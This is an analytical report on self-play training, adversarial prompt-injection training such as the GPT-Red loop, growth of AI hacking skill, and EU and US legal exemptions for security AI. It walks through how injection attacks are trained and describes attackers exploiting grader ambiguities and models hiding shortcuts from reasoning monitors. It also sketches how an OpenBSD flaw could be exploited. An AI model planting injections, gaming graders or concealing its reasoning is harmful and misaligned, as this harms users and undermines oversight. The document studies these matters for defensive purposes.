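*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one language model play two parts. As the proposer, it wrote short Python programs and inputs for them. As the solver, it had to work out a missing piece, which could be the output, the input or the program. A Python interpreter ran each proposed program twice and discarded it if it crashed or gave two different outputs. The interpreter later marked the solver's answers.

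The solver earned a reward for each correct answer. If it succeeded in a share s of its attempts at a problem, the proposer received 1 − s, or nothing if s was 0 or 1. For example, a problem that the solver got right twice in eight attempts would earn the proposer 0.75. This reward keeps the problems at a suitable difficulty, as an evenly matched opponent does in Go.

This experiment tests whether a language model can gain general ability without questions written by people. It isn't a contest between detection and evasion, because the proposer isn't trying to escape detection. Through self-play, a model with seven billion adjustable weights raised its average on six sets of maths problems from 27.5 to 38.4, and a version specialised in programming went from 23.9 to 39.1. Similar models trained on programming problems collected by people gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths. But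 self-play did not beat direct practice on maths problems, which took the best model with the same starting point as the first to 41.6.

Training the proposer added little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the first model's average across programming and maths rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both. The proposer still changed whenever the solver learned, because both parts used the same model, so this was not a strict test against a frozen opponent.

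In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models played noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, and the rules of each game were used to check the results. The average score of a model with four billion weights on eight tests of maths and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5. The same model reached 39.7 when trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, so just over half of the gain did not require an opponent.

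Training against fixed opponents improved reasoning less than self-play did. Against one of Google's smaller models, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the learner's win rate against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%, while its reasoning scores continued to improve.

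Models with little previous training in reasoning made most of these gains. One that already had such training improved only from 60.4 to 61.8. Liu and colleagues also tested several models in games against a stronger Google model. The four-billion-weight model won 18.7% of the time before self-play and 59.5% after it, but a model trained in the ordinary way to follow instructions won 57.6%. Self-play may therefore have given an unfinished model much of what other training would have given it.

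### Why the loop stalls

A proposer tends to find easier ways to earn its reward than inventing ever harder problems, which it could in principle do forever. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the loop for much longer than earlier studies, on theorems that a proof-checking program could verify. They rewarded the proposer for problems that were hard but solvable, and it drifted towards long, convoluted statements that taught the solver little. Eventually more than 80% of its problems were to prove that at least one of several things was true.

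Bailey and colleagues added a third part, a guide that scored each problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the solver had not yet proved. They wrote the guide's instructions after checking the proposer's problems for flaws during a long trial run, so some of the judgement still came from people. With the guide, a model with seven billion weights solved more of about 3,300 target problems than a related model almost a hundred times its size. The comparison favours the small model because it had practised on those problems for 200 rounds, while the large one had four attempts at each. The guided loop raised the projected final share of problems solved by 7% compared with ordinary training on the same problems.

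A strict checker matters even more than a well-designed reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of programs it had written. Accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% when the checker admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. It fell below 1% under every reward they tried when the checker admitted every program.

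In one version, the model answered each question 16 times, and each answer earned a reward equal to the share of the 16 that agreed with it. Sixteen identical wrong answers earned the full reward, and without the strict checker the model soon learned to produce them. Rewards based on the true output also failed, because the proposer wrote programs whose output varied from one run to the next, so there was no single right answer to learn. In a simpler language where every program had exactly one output, models trained on those rewards stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing.

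Even the stable runs eventually stopped improving, and late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were both valid and suitably difficult. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the proposer's problems stop becoming more varied early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, and suggests that the cause is a difference between games and language. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a form of cycling in which the proposer varies its questions within each round but returns to old types in later rounds.

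### Prompt injection and GPT-Red

Security contests have a clearer result. A prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions it should ignore. In a direct injection, a user enters the text to override rules set by the developer. In an indirect injection, somebody plants it in material the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file. The model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should ignore, and the attacker tries to make the planted ones look legitimate. Ignoring too much text is also a failure, just as blocking too much mail is for a spam filter, because an assistant that ignores everything in an email cannot deal with the email.

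GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a language model trained to write such injections so that the company can find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. The technical paper, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describes a loop in which the attacker trains alongside several defending models:

1. Choose an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web to answer a question, and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
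2. Let the attacker write text for one permitted place, for example a single search result. It can try drafts on the defender, see the response and revise them.
3. Check that the final attack stays within the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker gets nothing.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward the attacker if the defender carries out the harmful goal. Reward the defender if it resists and also completes the original task.
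6. Adjust both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely, and repeat.

The second condition in the defender's reward prevents the defender from winning by refusing to work. The check in step 3 resembles the strict checker in Pu's experiments because it stops the attacker from earning rewards for attacks that no real outsider could carry out.

Training against a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow range of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders. An early version of the attacker trained against nine, and its successful attacks on one often failed on the others. On one family of tasks, later versions of the attacker beat nearly all versions of the defender more often than earlier ones did. This is escalation by the comparison across years used for spam filters. Attackers that trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against unfamiliar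 ones, although the paper gives no figures for this.

GPT-Red's training started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so it did not have to learn language or computing from the contest. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train it as it used for reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its recent public GPT-5 models. That is on the scale of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on huge amounts of text.

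### How strong the attacker and defender became

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), describes a test based on scenarios from an earlier public competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, but GPT-5.1 was an older model, and part of the gap arose because GPT-Red could test its drafts against it. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it had to write a single attack and did much better when it could test its drafts first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

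OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best publicly available model four months earlier. Previous models had also been trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, and the announcement does not include a model trained for the same time without such attacks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them.

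Indirect injections remained a bigger problem. Wallace and colleagues kept some of the most successful attacks, and some whole types of task, out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in this held-out material, depending on the test. These attacks were unusually strong by design, and the tests left out the other safeguards a deployed model has. In the replicated competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time.

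KataGo learned to beat its earlier adversaries but then lost to a new one, which suggests a harder test for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could revise its attacks while testing GPT-5.6, but its training had ended before it was first used against that model. Testing GPT-5.6 with an attacker trained against it from the start would therefore give better evidence of its security than another test with GPT-Red.

### What OpenAI planned and what it did not

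The purpose of the project was to produce a powerful attacker, so the attacker does not count as an unplanned capability. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated system, trained by reinforcement learning, that found attacks on the company's browser agent.

OpenAI built GPT-Red to discover new attacks, but nobody specified the new class of direct injection that an early version found. These attacks reached success rates above 95% against GPT-5.1, and training reduced this to below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other researchers found the same class independently at around the same time, so training models against each other was not the only way to find it.

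GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its assigned goals, including cancelling another customer's order. GPT-Red had not trained on vending machines, but the paper lists success against unfamiliar systems among its aims. The transfer is therefore better evidence of a broad attacking skill than of an ability its developers did not expect.

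More surprisingly, some attackers learned to exploit ambiguities in the automatic graders' rules, so that reasonable answers from the defender counted as violations. Like the hide-and-seek agents that exploited errors in the simulated physics, they had found a weakness in the contest, and this skill would be of little use elsewhere. Evasion can also arise without a contest, because penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning may teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

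### Freezing one side

The best published frozen-opponent test for prompt injection comes from Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*. Their defender was a seven-billion-weight model that trained again after each round. Their attacker was a search program that asked a second model for ideas, recorded which kinds of attack had worked and concentrated on those. The second model itself never changed. The researchers ran the contest with both sides adapting, then held each side fixed in turn:

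| Who adapts | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

When both sides adapted for ten rounds, the attacker won less and less often. This was probably because the defender improved faster, not because the attacker got weaker, since the same search more than doubled the attacker's success against a fixed defender. But an attacker that adapts to one fixed target may only be learning that target's weaknesses, as the program that beat KataGo did. Yang and colleagues would have had to test the attackers from both runs on the same third model to find out whether an adapting defender produces a stronger attacker.

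The defender that faced fixed attacks has the best score in the table only because its test was the easiest. After three rounds, it had almost mastered those attacks and had little left to learn. When Yang and colleagues gave the defenders the same final test, it failed to stop 9.7% of attacks, compared with 4.2% for the defender whose attacker had adapted.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, ran a similar comparison with a nine-billion-weight model. Their attacker could plant several injections during one task and revise the later ones after seeing how the defender had reacted. Their final test used an attacker of this kind, so the success rates below compare defenders within each study, not between the two:

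| Study | No defensive training | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained against an adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 36.4% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41.3% | 31.0% | 25.8% |

Training on fixed attacks produced about 83% of the total improvement in Yang's study and 66% in Zhang's. Training against an adapting attacker produced the rest, which is consistent with the Avida and phage experiments.

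Some of the extra improvement may come from variety rather than adaptation. Yang's fixed attacks were the original ones from a public test, while the adapting attacker used a strong model to invent new attacks and favoured those that the defender was slow to notice. Without that preference, the attacker's success against the fixed defender reached only 51.0%, so the choice of reward mattered too. Replaying the attacks from one run against a new defender, as the Avida researchers did with parasites, would help separate variety from adaptation.

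Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training against past versions of an opponent helps. Without them, the defender fell for 28.1% of attacks, compared with 25.8% with them. In a separate comparison, which the researchers ran only once, keeping past versions of both sides produced a stronger attacker than keeping past versions of only one. Both benefits were modest.

The defender improved more afterwards, when it learned to imitate 5,760 successful examples, most of them from two stronger models working under attack. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 54.8% to 76.2%. The contest also helped here, because the trained attackers supplied the attacks that the stronger models had to resist. But the examples depended on ability those models already had.

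Both studies used one attacker and one defender at a time, or a small collection of past versions. In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) propose letting whole populations of attackers and safeguards evolve against each other. They present no experiments with language models, and consider it an open question whether such a contest would stabilise at the scale of the internet. They also warn that this method of hardening defences can be used to produce strong attacks.

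### General ability or skill at one task

OpenAI says that training GPT-5.6 against these attacks left "all normal capabilities" unaffected. The company's point is that the model did not become safer by refusing more requests or doing less. The statement also implies that the training, which apparently made GPT-5.6 much better at resisting the attacks, did not noticeably improve its other work.

The smaller studies show somewhat more change. Yang's defender completed 77.9% of tasks when nobody was attacking it, up from 63.2% before training. Its reward included points for progress on the user's task, so this improvement may not have come from the contest. Zhang's defender improved on the same measure only from 77.9% to 80.5% over its full training.

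OpenAI's statement does not cover the attacker, GPT-Red, which gained absolute skill at a dangerous task. GPT-Red can attack unfamiliar models in unfamiliar settings, with tools it did not train on, so its skill is much broader than that of the program that beat KataGo and lost to amateurs. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a programming agent, it did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy ones and kept making progress on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled.

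GPT-Red's success at these attacks is not evidence of greater general ability. Its knowledge of programming and language came from GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues mixed ordinary exercises into its training to keep it from losing abilities such as following instructions. The tests they describe all involve attacks on language models, so the results do not show whether GPT-Red also became better than GPT-5.5 at ordinary hacking, such as finding flaws in conventional software.

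## Whether contests or general training drive AI hacking skill

General-purpose models like the one behind GPT-Red have become much better at hacking since 2023. That year, the best of them could complete tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025, they were starting to complete tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI.

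### Measuring hacking skill in expert hours

AISI measures hacking skill by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated rate of success. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Collect self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and give each a length, the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest.
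2. Run a model on every exercise, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per exercise.
3. Use the success rates to estimate the length of exercise that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.
4. Repeat this for the best models at each date, and fit an exponential curve to the results.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which is about 5.9-fold growth a year. The horizon would take 39 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one.

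In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because the test was almost too easy for them. AISI's longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit also restricts recent models most, so it probably makes growth look slower than it was.

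The trend depends on a few models, but leaving out any one model before Mythos Preview still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, got a similar result in a separate study with ten security professionals. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

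### Simulated company networks

A real intrusion takes many steps in a row, so AISI also builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones. A later version of the same model completed it in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

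AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

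These runs were easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is still strong evidence of absolute skill, because the models found routes the range's designers had not put there.

Test scores are a poorer guide to how much a model helps a non-expert. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for AISI in which 157 participants attempted simulated attacks, half of them with access to AI models. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical training, but most such differences were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks,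 with or without AI. The trial ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, and half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused.

### Hacking skill and programming skill

If contests between attackers and defenders were driving these gains, hacking skill would probably be growing faster than related skills that nobody is contesting. Ordinary programming is the closest comparison available. The research non-profit METR measures time horizons for software tasks, and AISI used its results to calculate a doubling time since late 2024:

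| Skill | Estimate from | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AISI, November 2025 | Earlier trend | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking | AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Hacking | Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Software | AISI, from METR's results | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Hacking skill therefore did not grow faster than software skill over this period. It may have grown slightly more slowly, but METR's 4.2 months is within the range AISI gets by leaving out individual models, so the two rates could well be the same.

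Neither figure includes Mythos Preview. Adding it to METR's results shortens the software doubling time only to 4 months, while on AISI's hacking tests it was far above the trend. Hacking may have jumped ahead of programming in April 2026, but this is weak evidence of a separate cause, because one new model has a limited effect on a fitted trend and Mythos Preview's hacking horizon is very uncertain.

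Programming skill would naturally carry over to hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for zero-days, which are previously undiscovered flaws. Anthropic gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and revised its guess, just as programmers do when they look for an ordinary bug.

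It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of the data it has sent over a network that hasn't yet been acknowledged. An attacker could crash the machine by making it delete the only entry in this list and then add another after it. This required one number to be both below a certain value and above a higher one, which OpenBSD's method of comparing such numbers allowed. It subtracted one from the other, and when they are more than about two billion apart, the result is too large to store and comes out with the wrong sign. A missing check elsewhere let an attacker send a number that far away. Anthropic found this flaw and several dozen others in a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total.

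### Whether Anthropic trained for it

Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to take control) only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

A broader test ran models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest grades, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also reached the most serious grade, complete control of the program, on ten targets, while Opus 4.6 never did.

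A moderate improvement in general skill could produce such a jump, because an exploit fails if any of its steps fails. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and the model has one attempt at each. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete about 1% of exploits. At 95% per step, it will complete about 36%. Real models can go back and correct mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but exploits can go from almost never working to often working in this way without a new source of skill.

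Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attributed the model's hacking capabilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work independently. If that is right, these capabilities are strong examples of unplanned growth, but they came from general training rather than a contest.

Anthropic's statement is narrower than some accounts of it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks at all, but Anthropic's wording is consistent with including some security exercises among the programming tasks, as long as they were not there to produce these abilities. The statement is also not based on a measurement, since Carlini and colleagues did not compare Mythos Preview with a version trained differently.

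The ability was also not a complete surprise to Anthropic, which already tested for it regularly. Only a month earlier, however, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. By September, a model's makers could anticipate such an ability. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned GPT-6 Astra might reach the level OpenAI calls Critical, then concluded after further tests that it had. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

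### Leaving security out of training

Anthropic has since come close to testing the cause by deliberately leaving hacking tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and of Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. In the announcement that Willison quotes, the company said Opus 5 had still improved substantially at such tasks "as a result of becoming more generally capable".

Quartz (2026) compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time. Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

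The first result is the best evidence that general training is enough to teach a model to find flaws. The second suggests that exploiting them requires something more than general training. Opus 5 does not seem to have lacked programming skill, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model set new records on tests of programming and office work, ahead of Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 may have had security training that Opus 5 did not, or it may be better at long, difficult problems for another reason, such as its size. Anthropic has not published a comparison that would distinguish between these explanations.

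While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking skill, ITPro reported. If this works, developers can partly separate hacking skill from the programming skill that helps produce it.

OpenAI's models are weaker evidence for the general-training explanation, because the company has trained directly for security. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it trained to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. Later OpenAI models may have had similar training.

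The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on challenges it rated easy and from 17% to 39% on those it rated hard, while neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the ratings may not match what models find difficult. OpenAI's account of Astra covers its abilities and safeguards but not how much of its training was on security tasks. Astra's success on Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence of how far hacking skill has advanced, but it gives little indication of the cause.

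Direct training does not seem to have given OpenAI a large lead in the spring. Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking tests, as Epoch AI noted. The two companies apparently took different approaches to security training but reached about the same level, which is easier to explain if the skill came mostly from general training.

### The case for the contest

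A contest can raise AI hacking skill even if models are not trained against each other, because it gives companies and governments a reason to pay for security work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with an offer of $10 million in credits for developers working on cyber defence. OpenAI wants defenders to have its strongest models first, but it acknowledges that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can help someone repair the code or attack it. Aguirre and colleagues recommended that AI companies continue to develop advanced cyber capabilities while preventing new attackers from using them. A developer that expects its rivals to follow this advice has a reason to follow it too.

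The clearest government example is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that searched large open-source programs for planted flaws and repaired them without human help. The finalists found 86% of the planted flaws in 2025, up from 37% in the previous year's semi-finals, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The competition produced useful tools, but the teams built them largely around commercial language models, which also improved between the two rounds, so the increase doesn't show how much the competition added. The teams also competed against each other, not against an opponent that adapted the flaws to evade detection.

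Products for defenders create a larger and more lasting demand. OpenAI says that its Codex Security service has scanned more than 30 million code changes since March 2026, that human reviewers have marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and that software has judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to build its strongest models into the security tools that hospitals, utilities and banks already use. Customers who pay for such tools will want the next model to be better at finding flaws, a skill that also helps attackers.

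With Mythos Preview, however, the hacking skill seems to have come before the demand for it. Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers $100 million in credits to repair their software, because the model could already hack it. The project can't have caused that skill, although it may influence how Anthropic trains later models.

There are few figures on how much of their AI training companies devote to security. OpenAI was willing to devote a lot of computing power to an AI attacker, GPT-Red, but it targeted other language models rather than ordinary software. Security is also attractive to train on because developers can immediately check whether an attempt worked, for example by looking for a crash or a captured password.

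On current evidence, general training explains most of the improvement in finding flaws and probably a large part of the improvement in exploiting them. Security training may explain the rest of the improvement in exploitation, and rivalry is one reason to fund it. There is very little evidence that AI hacking skill comes from competing against an opponent that responds, as the abilities of the phages and the Avida parasites did.

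### How long a lead lasts

Companies have more reason to keep investing if their lead over others is short. One measure of that lead is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), put this gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on short exercises and one from the previous November on cyber ranges. AISI considers the cyber-range comparison weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

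Later estimates don't suggest that the gap has kept closing. In British and American government tests, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, The Decoder reported. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on hacking. Because the methods differ, these results don't show that the gap has widened either.

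If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open one can. With the same lag, open-weight models would match Astra's September 2026 abilities between January and April 2027. AISI warns against assuming that open models will reproduce sudden jumps on this schedule.

Defenders can use the delay to repair their systems with the closed models. Once an open-weight model catches up, its developer can't withdraw it, monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. The open-weight model may also be cheaper to use. A full attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with either of the closed models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

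Attackers are already using such models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It partly attributes the rise to cheap open models combined with software that security professionals had built for red-teaming. The speed, scale and cost of the attacks have changed, but so far the attackers have exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the agency says the tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

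### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train several copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, and then give them all the same tests of hacking and programming:

| Copy | Additional training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary programming tasks | How much hacking skill comes from general training |
| B | Fixed security exercises | Compared with A, what security practice adds |
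| C | An opponent that adapts to the model | Compared with B, what a live contest adds |
| D | The opponents recorded during C's training | Compared with C, whether the opponent has to respond |

Copy D does the same job as the replayed parasites in Avida.

Companies could provide evidence more cheaply by publishing data from models they have already trained. The most useful data would be the share of each model's training spent on security tasks and its hacking scores before and after that training. If security training is the main cause of hacking skill, hacking scores should rise sharply during it while programming scores change little. If general training is the main cause, models with equal programming scores should be about equally good at hacking, regardless of how much security training they received.

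Outsiders can already run a small version of the first three comparisons on open-weight models. The results might not hold for much larger models, but the outsiders would know exactly what each copy had practised.

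## Why security systems escape outside scrutiny

Outsiders can't run those comparisons on the strongest models, because only the developers can retrain them. According to the arms-race claim, this is typical of security work, where outsiders learn less about a system than they would about similar software, or have less power to stop it. The law may exempt security systems, their owners may keep them secret from opponents, and the systems may act too fast for anyone to supervise.

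### Exemptions in the EU's AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy. Article 2(3) excludes any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs it. Recital 24 justifies this exclusion mainly on the basis of who has the power to regulate. EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, and international law already governs the use of military force. The recital also mentions the operational needs of national security work, which may include secrecy.

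The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army and a bank use the same model to look for software flaws, the exclusion doesn't cover the bank. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers police work. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, national security is hard to distinguish from public security, and a future court ruling could narrow the exclusion.

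Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but point 5(b) exempts systems that detect financial fraud (European Union, 2024). A bank can therefore block a payment because of a fraud score without meeting the high-risk duties, although data-protection law still applies. Point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, has no such exception. A government system that accuses claimants of fraud and demands the money back would probably be high-risk.

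Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are also high-risk. But recital 55 of the European Union's AI Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, because safety components directly protect equipment or people from physical harm. Safety components would therefore include software that shuts a valve when the pressure rises, but not software that looks for intruders on the same plant's network. This exclusion could be contested, because recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, and the Act's definition of a safety component includes anything whose failure endangers health or safety. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a document in which the Commission expected AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk.

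None of these exceptions makes much practical difference yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs. Systems already on the market before the new dates need not comply unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment did not change Article 2(3) or the fraud exception. Until December 2027, a fraud detector and a credit-scoring system are equally free of these duties, so the delay has so far reduced scrutiny more than the exemptions have.

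Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Their developers must assess severe risks and report serious incidents, even for models sold for cyber defence.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's legislature also passed an AI law in 2024, aimed at discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The law exempted anti-malware, cybersecurity and spam-filtering technology, along with anti-fraud technology that did not use facial recognition (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The exemption did not apply if the technology made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. A spam filter that blocked a newsletter was therefore exempt, but a fraud detector that led a lender to refuse somebody a loan was not. The list of exempt technologies in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary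 Amendment L 001* (2024) left out anti-fraud and cybersecurity technology, but the list in its *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024) included both.

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Legislators first postponed it to June 2026, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. The repeal came a few weeks before the old law was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law begins on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

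The arguments for replacing Colorado's old law had little to do with security. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that critics expected it to be expensive and feared that technology companies would avoid the state. Rice's *SB 189* (2026) says the governor had worried about the law's effect on innovation since he signed it.

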